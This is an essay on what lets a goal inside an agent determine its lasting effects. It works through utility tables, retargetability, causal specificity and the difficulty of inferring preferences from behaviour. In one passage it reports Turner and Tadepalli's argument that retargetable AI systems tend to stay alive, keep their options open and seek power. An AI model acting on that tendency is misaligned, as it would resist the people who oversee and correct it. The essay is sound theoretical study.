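# What a Mind Needs for a Goal to Determine Its Effects

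## The question, with a small agent as an example

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions. Researchers usually describe an agent by what it is trying to bring about, often using a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. An agent can fit such a description without having a separate part that contains the goal and controls everything else.

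A programmer can create a file, label it "utility function", and write in it that a world full of orchards scores 1 and every other world scores 0. If no other part of the program reads the file, the program behaves as it did before. In a different program, the same file may determine everything the machine does. Whether the goal written in the file affects what the machine does therefore depends on how the rest of the program uses the file.

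### Where the question comes from

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2023), asks what determines the effects of a mind. He defines these effects as every difference between the world as it is and the world as it would have been without that mind. He is interested in their direction rather than their size, which depends on how strong the mind is. He also leaves out effects that are only steps toward something else, since the mind may undo them later, as a builder takes down scaffolding. That leaves the mind's ultimate effects, the lasting differences it makes to the world.

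Benson-Tilsen uses "mind" to mean something that has large effects in the same way that humanity does when it reshapes the Earth. The comparison with humanity excludes things like a powerful bomb, which also has large effects for its size. The definition relies on this example and deliberately leaves open what a mind looks like inside.

Benson-Tilsen's reason for asking is practical. Suppose someone outside the mind, a specifier, wants to choose its ultimate effects. The specifier needs a theory of what to adjust and why adjusting it will work, because they can't just run the mind, inspect all the results, and keep adjusting it until everything comes out right. He points out that nobody can check even a list-sorting program that way, because there are too many lists.

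Two months later, in *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* (2023), he decided that he had been wrong to look for a "rudder", an element that an outsider can easily tweak to steer the mind. A rudder steers only when it is attached to a ship, so he asked instead what an agent must have to be able to go in a specified direction.

He sets two pictures against each other here. People talk of putting a goal into an agent, and the phrase suggests a goal slot, a place where one goal can replace another while the rest of the agent stays the same. On the slot picture the agent is complete except for one missing part, and the specifier's job is to supply that part. Benson-Tilsen asks instead about the mental context in which a goal unfolds "so that the goal is a goal". On the context picture, some symbols in a machine amount to a goal because of what the machinery around them does with them, and most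 of what a specifier needs to understand is that machinery. The pictures are compatible. An agent may well have a slot, but then the context makes it a slot, and someone who knows only where the slot is does not yet know why filling it has any effect. (Whether minds that grow largely under their own power come to have one is a further dispute.)

The slot picture remains in use. *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*, a post of March 2026, describes an "agent with a goal-shaped hole", which waits for a specification and then pursues it. The post also describes the reverse, a goal that can achieve nothing until it attaches to outside machinery, as a virus needs a cell's machinery to reproduce. The comparison helps up to a point, but a virus carries the parts that let it attach to a cell. A line in an unread file has no such parts, so everything that would make it a goal has to come from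 the agent.

### The classical agent

It helps to have an agent with all its parts in view. The classical agent has three: a utility function, a world model that predicts what follows from each possible action, and a planner, a procedure that takes the goal and the world model and returns an action. Its rule comes from expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sums up as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. For an action a,

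EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

P(o|a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. An action's expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the action makes each one. The planner computes the expected utility of every available action and picks the action with the highest, or any of the highest if several tie.

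The classical agent's parts are separate by construction. In the formula, U comes from the utility function, P comes from the world model, and the planner multiplies, adds and compares. *decomposing agency capabilities without desires* divides agents along similar lines, into goals, planning capacity, situational awareness and implementation capacity (the means of carrying out a plan, such as tools or money). It treats planning capacity as a function that takes a situation and a goal and returns an action. It also warns that these features may exist only as an intertwined mess in some agents, though other possible agents keep them cleanly separate.

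Decision theory has not shown that every rational agent is built like this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a representation theorem in 1944 for known probabilities, and Leonard Savage extended it in 1954 to an agent's own degrees of belief. If an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms (for instance, that it can compare any two gambles and that its preferences never run in a circle), then some utility function exists whose expected values rank the gambles just as the agent does. The theorem is about the agent's preferences and does not imply that the agent contains a table of utilities.

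Philosophers disagree about what a utility function is. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rivals to the theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), contrasts realists, who think it corresponds to a real quantity such as strength of desire, with formalists, who think it is only a convenient way to represent preferences. The dispute matters to a specifier because, if the formalists are right about an agent, a specifier who opened it up might find no utility function to edit, even if a utility function neatly summed up the agent's behaviour. The classical agent's utility function is, by stipulation, a working component.

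### Pond, orchard, car park

Here is a classical agent small enough to work through by hand. It has three actions, each of which leads to a pond, an orchard or a car park. Its world model consists of nine probabilities.

| | Pond | Orchard | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Action 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Action 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The agent's utility function is a smaller table, with one number for each place. Suppose the pond has utility 1 and the other two places have utility 0. Action 1 then has expected utility 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8. Action 2 has expected utility 0.2 and action 3 has 0.05, so the agent takes action 1.

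Suppose we swap two entries in the utility table, so that the orchard has utility 1 and the pond 0, and leave the probabilities and the planner unchanged. The expected utilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.05, so the agent takes action 2. If the car park has the utility of 1 instead, they become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and the agent takes action 3. The slot picture is most convincing in cases like this, where changing one small table is enough to change what the agent does.

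Even so, the table does not guarantee a result. Benson-Tilsen's example is an *omnipotent* classical agent, which always brings about the outcome with the highest utility. The three-action agent is limited to what its actions can achieve. When it aims for the orchard, it ends up at the pond one time in five and in the car park one time in ten.

An observer also cannot always tell from the utility table alone where the agent will end up. If the pond has utility 1, the car park 0.95 and the orchard 0, the pond still ranks highest. But action 1 now has expected utility 0.8 + 0.095 = 0.895, and action 3 has 0.05 + 0.855 = 0.905, so the agent takes action 3 and most likely ends up in the car park. The agent has not made a mistake, because the car park is nearly as good as the pond and the agent can reach it more reliably. The agent switches to action 3 when the car park's utility passes 0.9375.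 A specifier who assumed that ranking the pond first would send the agent there would be surprised, and could have predicted the outcome only by consulting the world model as well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point, that the spacing of utilities matters as well as their order, with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If the walker assigns utility 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry with an umbrella and 0 to getting wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

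The agent's choice depends on how the utilities compare with one another, not on their absolute size. If we double every utility in the three-action agent's original table and add 5, the pond scores 7 and the other places score 5. The expected utilities become 6.6, 5.4 and 5.1, so the agent still takes action 1. The 7 affects the choice only because the planner compares it with the other entries.

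An agent with three actions and three places is a useful example because every part is visible, so one can change a part and see what happens to the choice. It does not really need a theory, since a specifier could test every case in an afternoon.

### An agent outside its world

The three-action agent's environment also never alters its internal workings, though the tables don't show this. No action leads to a place where something rewrites the utility function or breaks the planner. An agent modelled this way, as separate from its environment and interacting with it only through observations and actions, is called a Cartesian agent, after Descartes's division of mind from matter.

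Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the idea in *Embedded Agency* with Alexei, a video game player. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the presses that score best. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent, is the theoretical model of such a player. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can generate, and picks the action with the highest expected total future reward.

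Unlike the three-action agent, AIXI has no table of places that a specifier could edit. Its rewards arrive from the environment along with its observations, so redirecting it would require changing which events the environment rewards. The boundary between agent and environment is just as strict, though. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", meaning that nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a clean separation, in which agent and environment interact through channels of action and observation, as typical of single-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which one system learns from rewards.

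Real agents live inside the world they act on. Demski and Garrabrant give Alexei a counterpart, Emmy, who is part of her environment, smaller than it, and made of the same stuff. She can have trouble even applying the expected-utility formula. One standard definition of P(o|a) is the probability that a and o both happen divided by the probability that a happens. If Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not take action 3, its probability is zero, and her estimate of what it would lead to is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The three-action agent avoids this problem only because its designer filled in all three rows beforehand.

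In the classical Cartesian agent, outcomes are already sorted into the categories that the utility function uses, and the agent's parts do not change. Benson-Tilsen does not regard this agent as a realistic model of a capable mind. In his later note *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, he argues that a capable mind keeps changing at a deep level, and that any architecture we can write down today, including the classical one, would probably not survive those changes. The classical agent's simplicity makes it a useful test case, because if a goal needs support even there, it needs at least as much in other agents.

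### Names for the parts

The goal element, for which Benson-Tilsen coined the word "telopheme", is the part of a mind that specifies the mind's ultimate effects. In the three-action agent, it is the table of three utilities.

The supporting structure ("telophore") is the smallest set of other parts that makes the goal element determine those effects. It has to be the smallest because otherwise it could include the whole rest of the agent, and then nobody could know that the table determines the effects without knowing everything about the agent. Benson-Tilsen thinks that we often need to know less than that. For example, it is enough to know that a world model correctly predicts the consequences of the available actions, whatever else it contains.

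The goal-making process ("telotect") is whatever produces the goal element and its supporting structure. For the three-action agent, that is whoever filled in the tables and wrote the planner. For humanity, it includes biological evolution, although Benson-Tilsen thinks that humans do not have a goal element, "at least not yet".

Benson-Tilsen has since come to doubt that the first two can be separated. In reply to a comment on the essay, he conceded that the concepts as he had presented them "don't really work", because a mind can value a certain process, or certain properties of its own thinking, and such a value is part of both the goal and the machinery. The three-action agent cannot have such a value, because its table has entries only for places.

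## What it means for one element to determine a mind's ultimate effects

The utility table of the three-action agent seems to determine where the agent ends up, but the planner, the nine probabilities and the electricity supply also play a part, so it is hard to say what is special about the table. Benson-Tilsen works out most of an answer in *Fundamental question*, the April 2023 essay, posted as tsvibt (2023), in which he first asked what determines a mind's effects. He rewords the question many times, and each rewording rules something out. In the comments, he calls this method "redescription" and compares it to running one's hands over an object.

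### Which effects count

Benson-Tilsen asks about the direction of a mind's effects because knowing their size would not help a specifier redirect them. Someone who learned why a strong mind plants more orchards than a weak one would still not know how to get the strong mind to dig ponds instead. He warns that "direction" is only a metaphor. It suggests that something short, like a compass bearing, could sum up everything a mind does, which may be false. He switches to the plural "directions" to allow for effects that no single bearing describes.

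He asks about final effects and leaves out intermediate ones because "any reversible effect might be reversed". A commenter was suspicious of the terms "reversible" and "final". On the "block universe" view of time, past, present and future all exist equally, so nothing is ever undone. And after long enough, everything a mind has done may disappear into an "entropic mess", leaving no final effects to ask about. The commenter suggested speaking of a first-order approximation to the direction of the effects, in both space and time.

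Benson-Tilsen replied that the relevant order of events is whatever order things get settled in, which need not be the order of physical causes. He wanted to avoid ruling out acausal trades, bargains between parties who never interact but can reason about each other. He conceded that "reversible" needs more explanation and asked readers to take it on faith for now that the obvious intuition has some basis.

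That leaves the point about entropy unanswered. If every mind's effects end in the same featureless state, then all minds literally have the same ultimate effects, and nothing in any mind determines what they are. A specifier could avoid this by treating the whole course of history as the outcome, so that a billion years of orchards still counts even if nothing comes after it. The three-action agent doesn't raise the problem because the example ends when the agent arrives somewhere.

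### Two answers that do not help

In one sense, all of a mind's neurons or transistors, together with everything that reaches it from outside, determine its effects, since together they are a sufficient cause. But a specifier can't learn from this which of them to change.

Looking for the smallest sufficient cause doesn't help much. In most physical objects everything affects everything else, sometimes a lot, so the smallest sufficient cause may turn out to be the whole mind and its surroundings. Even if it were smaller, a specifier with a map of the relevant neurons would not know how they work with the rest or what altering them would do. Benson-Tilsen compares this to asking where in a computer addition happens. It may happen in the arithmetic unit, but adding very large numbers also involves the memory, and adding large arrays may involve the graphics processor. Answering that it happens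 somewhere in the computer misses the point of the question. Similarly, someone who asks why you moved your hand like that wants to hear that you were trying to make a snapping noise, and even an accurate list of the neurons that fired would not tell them that.

The other unhelpful answer is that a mind's effects are whatever they turn out to be, which leaves the specifier to run the mind and adjust it until the results look right. Benson-Tilsen grants that this works when the specifier can check every case, as with the three-action agent. Checking every case is already impractical for his example of a sorting program, because twenty different items can come in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 77 years for lists of that length alone. A mind's ultimate effects also last, so a specifier who waits to see them may be unable to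 undo them and try again.

### Five criteria

Benson-Tilsen then splits the question into what within a mind can specify its effects and how an outsider can use that element to specify them. Outsiders may use quite different methods, such as changing the training data, adjusting some of the mind's machinery, or adding new machinery. But he suspects that almost all of them would need to understand much the same structure in the mind, whatever effects they want. The element to look for would therefore depend mostly on the mind, and he gradually adds conditions that it must meet.

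The element must determine the effects *counterfactually*, meaning that if it had been different, the mind would have had different effects. The three-action agent's utility table meets this condition. A file that no part of the program reads fails it, and so does a log in which the planner records each choice after making it. The log matches the agent's behaviour perfectly, but editing it doesn't change that behaviour. Besides physical tampering, Benson-Tilsen counts suppositions such as "what if the mind lets the specifier veto actions", which describe a different design and need not correspond to a change in any one piece of matter.

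This condition alone is far too easy to meet, because if everything in a mind influences everything else a little, every element meets it. So the element must also be *comprehensive*, meaning that it determines the mind's ultimate effects so thoroughly that the details of the rest of the mind hardly matter. The other parts work towards those effects, and none of them overrides the element or gradually weakens its influence, even when the mind changes itself. The utility function of an omnipotent classical agent is comprehensive, but a rule that prescribes one action, such as "always let go of hot things", is not, because a mind that plans will tend to override the rule when it interferes with its plans.

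The whole mind is also trivially comprehensive, but it gives a specifier nothing convenient to adjust. Benson-Tilsen therefore wants the element to be *dense*, meaning small for how much it determines. Three numbers that redirect an entire agent are dense. A book listing a move for every possible chess position would completely determine the play of anyone who followed it, but it would be vastly larger than any chess program, and changing the style of play would require rewriting it page by page.

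The element must be *wieldy* as well as small, because a small element is no use if the specifier can't work with it. Benson-Tilsen means that it should be expressed in a language that the specifier speaks or could learn, and should concern the kind of thing the specifier cares about. A table with entries for "pond", "orchard" and "car park" is wieldy for someone who wants an orchard. Benson-Tilsen lists neurons, transistors, probability distributions and the weights of a neural network (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) among the things that probably can't qualify, because people don't ultimately care about their values.

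Finally, the element must be *knowable*, meaning that the specifier can know that it does this job. In his later essay, tsvibt mentions a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from axioms. Because we understand how it works, we can know that its conclusions will follow from the axioms without knowing what they are. A setting that has given the right result in ten trials for reasons nobody understands fails this condition, because even if it controls the machine, the specifier can't count on it in the eleventh trial.

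The table below applies the criteria to a classical agent's utility function, one neuron in a brain, and a hard-wired reflex such as letting go of a hot object.

| | Utility function | Single neuron | Hard-wired reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Yes | Usually very slightly | Yes, for one movement |
| Comprehensive | Yes, if the agent is powerful enough | No | No |
| Dense | Yes | No: tiny, but it fixes almost nothing | No: small, but it fixes little |
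| Wieldy | Only if its outcomes match the specifier's concepts | No | For the movement, not for lasting effects |
| Knowable | Yes, from the agent's design | Rarely | Yes, for the movement |

A reflex governs a movement, but a mind's other aims can limit what that movement affects. A cook holding a hot dish can feel the urge to let go and still carry it to the table, because she wants dinner more than she wants to spare her fingers. A specifier might well start with reflexes anyway, because they are easy to find, describe and test.

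If a decision is finely balanced, one extra impulse from a single neuron might tip it, and the consequences could be enormous. But on another day the same impulse would tip a different decision, or none at all, so a specifier could not use the neuron to produce a particular effect.

The utility function is the best candidate for an element that determines a mind's ultimate effects, but only if the specifier has a faithful translation from human language about possible worlds into the agent's language about them. Benson-Tilsen calls this a "big if". Without such a translation, the specifier can write a new goal but can't tell which world that goal refers to.

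### Retargetability

Nobody seems to have turned the five criteria into a single formal definition, but several existing definitions cover parts of them. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, came close to the idea of a replaceable goal. They consider a decision procedure that takes a parameter θ as input, such as a utility function, and write f(X|θ) for how strongly it favours a set of outcomes X, for example the probability that it chooses one of them. The procedure is simply retargetable from a set A to a set B if a single rearrangement φ of the parameter always reverses a preference for A:

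whenever f(A|θ) > f(B|θ), it is also the case that f(A|φ·θ) < f(B|φ·θ).

Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Pac-Man as an example. If the character goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. A is death and B contains the two fruits. Suppose a player picks the outcome with the highest utility, and its utility function favours death. If we swap the utilities of death and the cherry, the player goes for the cherry. If we swap death with the apple instead, it goes for the apple. Each utility function that leads to death therefore has two variants that lead to survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of this. If n rearrangements each turn a parameter that favours A into one that favours B, and never produce the same result twice, then among the variants of any parameter at least n times as many favour B as favour A. From this they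 argue that retargetable systems tend to stay alive and keep their options open, and thus to seek power.

The three-action agent behaves in the same way. Let A be the pond, and let B be the orchard and the car park together. With utility 1 for the pond and 0 elsewhere, the agent reaches the pond with probability 0.8. If we move the 1 to the orchard or the car park, the agent ends up in B with probability 0.8 or 0.95, respectively. So B is the more likely outcome under two of the three utility tables.

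For the classical agent, this captures the counterfactual criterion that changing one input while the machinery stays fixed changes the outcome. But the definition also covers other kinds of player. One that chooses at random among the three outcomes of the Pac-Man example counts as retargetable from death to fruit, although it ignores its parameter. Whatever the parameter is, the player is twice as likely to choose a fruit as death, so there is never a preference for death to reverse, and the condition holds trivially. Another of the paper's examples, a player that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1, also counts as retargetable, although its number does not describe any outcome. Of the procedures the paper describes, only a "stubborn" player that always chooses death fails the condition.

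The definition can also hold in one direction without holding in the other. The maximising player is simply retargetable from death to the fruits but not from the fruits to death, because no single swap turns both a preference for cherries and a preference for apples into a preference for death. A specifier needs more, since they want to be able to reach any outcome they might choose. For trained systems, Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process. The parameter can be a reward function that the developers supply during training, which places it in the goal-making process. A training process could be easy to retarget and still produce finished agents with nothing inside them for a specifier to edit.

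### Changing the world and watching the agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would set them differently if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

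They illustrate the test with a mouse on three squares of ice. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, and with probability 0.25 it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so right is the better choice. Suppose an experimenter then reduces the chance that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse has time to learn this. Choosing right would succeed with probability 0.3 and choosing left with probability 0.7, so a mouse that wants cheese would switch to the left.

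The same method can separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse no longer adapts to how slippery the ice is, because it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in the model, but the mouse still adapts to changes in the cheese's location, so Kenton and colleagues label the cheese as its objective. They prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and objectives under certain assumptions, including that the agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes.

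This is close to Benson-Tilsen's distinction between ultimate and intermediate effects, and it gives an experimental way to draw that distinction. But the objective it identifies is the cheese, a variable in the world. It doesn't identify the goal element inside the mouse that makes cheese the objective, or show whether anyone could change it. Kenton and colleagues also note that the counterfactual criterion is weak on its own. Discussing Flint's earlier proposal to recognise agents by whether one can redirect them, they point out that intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome.

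A system can have an obvious goal element and still fail their test. If somebody changes where the three actions lead but leaves the agent's nine probabilities alone, the agent goes on choosing as before. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known this, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose behaviour stays fixed once training ends.

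What counts as an objective also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the real objective, the procedure instead labels that objective's immediate causes as objectives. One common design in reinforcement learning has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts their reward. A detailed model of it contains two agents, an actor whose objective is a high score from the critic and a critic whose objective is accurate prediction. A coarser model contains a single agent whose objective is reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate, so the objective a specifier finds depends on the model's level of detail.

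### Measuring control in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, offer a number where the other two definitions give only a yes or no. They were not writing about goals. They wanted to compare DNA with other causes in the cell and tested their measure on a simple model of how cells produce messenger RNA. Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, introduces the idea with light switches: a dimmer gives finer control over the brightness of a room than an on-off switch, so it is a more specific cause. Their measure is

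I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E|Ĉ).

C is the cause and E is the effect. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and three equally likely outcomes have log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. The hat on C means that someone sets the cause from outside instead of observing it. The formula therefore gives how much, on average, setting the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect.

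For the three-action agent, let C be the place that gets utility 1 while the others get 0, and suppose the specifier picks each place a third of the time. Let E be the place where the agent ends up.

- With the pond as the goal, the chances of pond, orchard and car park are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.922 bits.
- With the orchard as the goal, they are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, with an entropy of 1.157 bits.
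- With the car park as the goal, they are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, with an entropy of 0.569 bits.

The average of these entropies, H(E|Ĉ), is 0.883 bits. Across all three settings, the agent ends up at the pond 35% of the time, in the orchard 28.3% and in the car park 36.7%, so H(E) is 1.576 bits. The specificity of the goal is 1.576 − 0.883, or about 0.69 bits.

An omnipotent agent would score 1.585 bits, because each goal would lead to exactly one place. The three-action agent also scores 1.585 bits if we count its choice of action as the effect. Its goal completely determines what it does, but determines where it ends up less than half as well, entirely because its actions are unreliable.

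The cause has to be set from outside because something can correlate with an action without influencing it. In *Signals that make a Difference*, Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville describe an organism that sends a signal to the part of it that acts and, as a by-product, sends an identical copy down a channel that leads nowhere. The copy carries as much information about the organism's action as the original, so a predator could use it to predict what the organism will do, but the copy has no influence on the action. The log in which the planner records its choices also has no influence on the planner's actions, so its specificity is zero.

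Griffiths and colleagues show that the measure is not well defined until someone specifies how often each setting of the cause occurs. If the specifier only ever chooses between the pond and the orchard, half the time each, the figure for the three-action agent falls to 0.32 bits. If the specifier always chooses the pond, it falls to zero, although the agent is the same. In a biological case that Weber discusses, cells can cut and rejoin the RNA from a certain fruit-fly gene in 38,016 ways, which gives that process a specificity of 15.2 bits, while the gene's DNA scores zero because it is the same in all the cells under study. Weber proposes counting only the variation that could arise naturally and leave the organism working normally. A specifier could similarly count only the goals that someone might want to give the agent, but the result would describe the specifier as well as the mind.

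It is also somewhat unclear what the measure captures. Bourrat argues in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* that "causal specificity" covers at least two concepts, and measures based on information theory have mostly captured only one of them.

For a specifier, though, the more serious problem is that other parts of the agent can score as high as the goal does. The specifier can leave the pond at utility 1 and instead swap rows in the world model, so that the agent believes action 2, or action 3, leads to the pond with probability 0.8. The agent then takes that action, but the action's real effects haven't changed. If the specifier chooses with equal probability among the true table and the two false ones, deceiving the agent produces the same three actions, and the same 0.69 bits, as changing what it wants. Replacing the entire agent with one of three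 others could also give 0.69 bits, so the measure ignores density too.

Benson-Tilsen's requirement that the element be comprehensive separates the goal from the false belief, at least in an agent that learns. Such an agent would find that action 3 keeps taking it to the car park and would correct its probabilities, so the deception would stop working, whereas nothing in the classical agent corrects its utilities.

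### Minds with no such element

Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether every mind has an element that meets his criteria. He writes that people's intuitions about "values" and "intents", and the study of decision theory, suggest that such an element is possible or even natural. But he allows that in some minds no small set of small elements comprehensively determines the effects. So he considers the easier question of whether there is any mind whose effects something determines densely.

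If someone outside a mind controls it in every detail, no element inside it ultimately determines its effects. Benson-Tilsen thinks such a mind would be nearly useless, since the point of making a mind is to use understanding and creativity that its maker doesn't have to supply. He also doesn't accept that a maker determines a mind's effects simply by having made it. If the mind finds new ideas on its own, the maker still has to explain what connects those ideas to the effects the maker wanted. Benson-Tilsen calls leaving out this explanation a "shell game".

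In other minds, something may determine the effects without being an object that a specifier could locate and replace. Benson-Tilsen suggests that it could be a property, a tendency or a balance among several processes. Control might keep passing from one centre to another, so a specifier who edited the current centre would change only the one about to lose control. Or the mind might decide by something like parliamentary debate among its parts, in which case replacing one member would change the decision only when the vote was close.

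## Why a stored item counts as a goal only relative to what reads it

The classical agent's planner picks the action with the highest expected utility, but a programmer could just as easily write one that picks the lowest. Suppose we give the three-action agent such a planner and keep its utility table, which assigns 1 to the pond and 0 to the orchard and the car park. The expected utilities of the three actions are still 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05. The agent now takes action 3, which leads to the pond 5% of the time, so with the same table it avoids the place it used to seek.

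The agent takes action 3 because that action is the best of the three at avoiding the pond. It therefore ends up in the car park nine times in ten, but it hasn't acquired the car park as its goal. If we added a fourth action that always led to the orchard, the agent would take that one instead, because it would then never reach the pond.

Other planners would get other goals from the same table. A maximising planner that reads the entries from right to left would assign the 1 to the car park. It would also choose action 3, but for a different reason. The fourth action would distinguish the two planners, because the right-to-left agent would ignore it and keep heading for the car park.

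Such conventions are common, as when golfers want low scores and footballers want high ones. Programmers write "costs" for a program to minimise and "rewards" for it to maximise, and a list of numbers without a label could be either. A specifier who wants the minimising agent to reach the pond can write 0 for the pond and 1 for the other two places. The expected utilities become 0.2, 0.8 and 0.95, and the agent takes action 1. But the specifier has to know which planner will read the numbers before choosing them.

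### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Someone who can only watch an agent has to infer both its goal and its planner from its behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this is impossible without further assumptions. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from how they behave. Most versions of the method assume that people either choose optimally or make random mistakes. Human mistakes are often systematic, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a machine could infer without knowing how rational a person was.

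Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with three mathematical objects. The policy π gives the action the person takes in each situation. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's rationality, irrationality and biases. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π. To rule out ordinary ignorance, they suppose that the observer knows the entire policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

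An observer can't recover the reward function from the policy alone, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. For example, someone who spends their life planting orchards might hate orchards but have a planner that ignores the hatred.

The reversed planner gives a less contrived example. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

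(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A perfectly rational person with reward function R and a perfectly anti-rational person with reward function −R do the same thing in every situation. We could give the three-action agent the minimising planner and a table that assigns −1 to the pond and 0 to the other places. The actions would then have expected utilities of −0.8, −0.2 and −0.05, and the agent would choose the lowest, which is action 1, just as the original agent does. Adding a fourth action or changing the probabilities would not make the two agents behave differently.

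The difference matters in inverse reinforcement learning, even if these may be two ways of describing the same goal in the agent, because the observer plans to give the inferred reward function to a machine with its own planner. If that machine maximises −R, it works against the person it was supposed to help, since −R made sense with a different planner.

A policy's regret is how much less it earns than the best policy would have. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the helping machine adopts, some reward function that fits the evidence gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

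### Why simplicity does not pick out the right answer

An observer could choose the simplest compatible pair of planner and reward function, as scientists usually choose the simplest theory when many fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object.

Any program that outputs a compatible pair becomes a program for the policy if we add a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Conversely, a program for the policy needs only a few more lines to output any of these odd pairs:

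- A planner that always returns the policy, with a reward function that is 0 everywhere. This person wants nothing and acts from fixed habits.
- A planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. This person is perfectly rational and always wants to do exactly what they are doing.
- The negatives of that planner and that reward function. This person always does the worst thing by their own standards.

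All of these pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible. Negating both p and R takes very little code, so the pair (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R) for any p and R, and we can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair of planner and reward function has the one-character description "0" and every other pair has a very long one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function, have short programs. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

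They also suspect, with arguments but no proof, that the correct pair for a human is much more complicated than the odd ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would count against it. A description of a person's reward function and planner has to include the exact form of their biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for various goods. A full description would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them, so the policy alone may not contain all the information the description needs.

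The conjecture is plausible for humans, but it does not hold for the classical agent. A maximising planner and a table with three entries already make a very short description, so simplicity doesn't count against the natural answer, but it also doesn't favour that answer over the reversed planner with the negated table.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar results hold for measures that include a program's running time, at least if the planner can read the reward function's code. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the odd pairs above, but one can get around it by using one odd pair in some situations and another in the rest. It also doesn't exclude the minus signs, because they add almost no complexity to either the planner or the reward function.

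### Extra assumptions, or a look inside

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that we can know what other people want. Because we constantly make such judgements and often agree about them, they infer that people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. One example is that people rarely do the opposite of what would get them what they want. Observations can't establish this, since they fit the opposite assumption equally well, but an observer who starts with enough such assumptions may be able to learn the rest from behaviour.

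The observer may also be able to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

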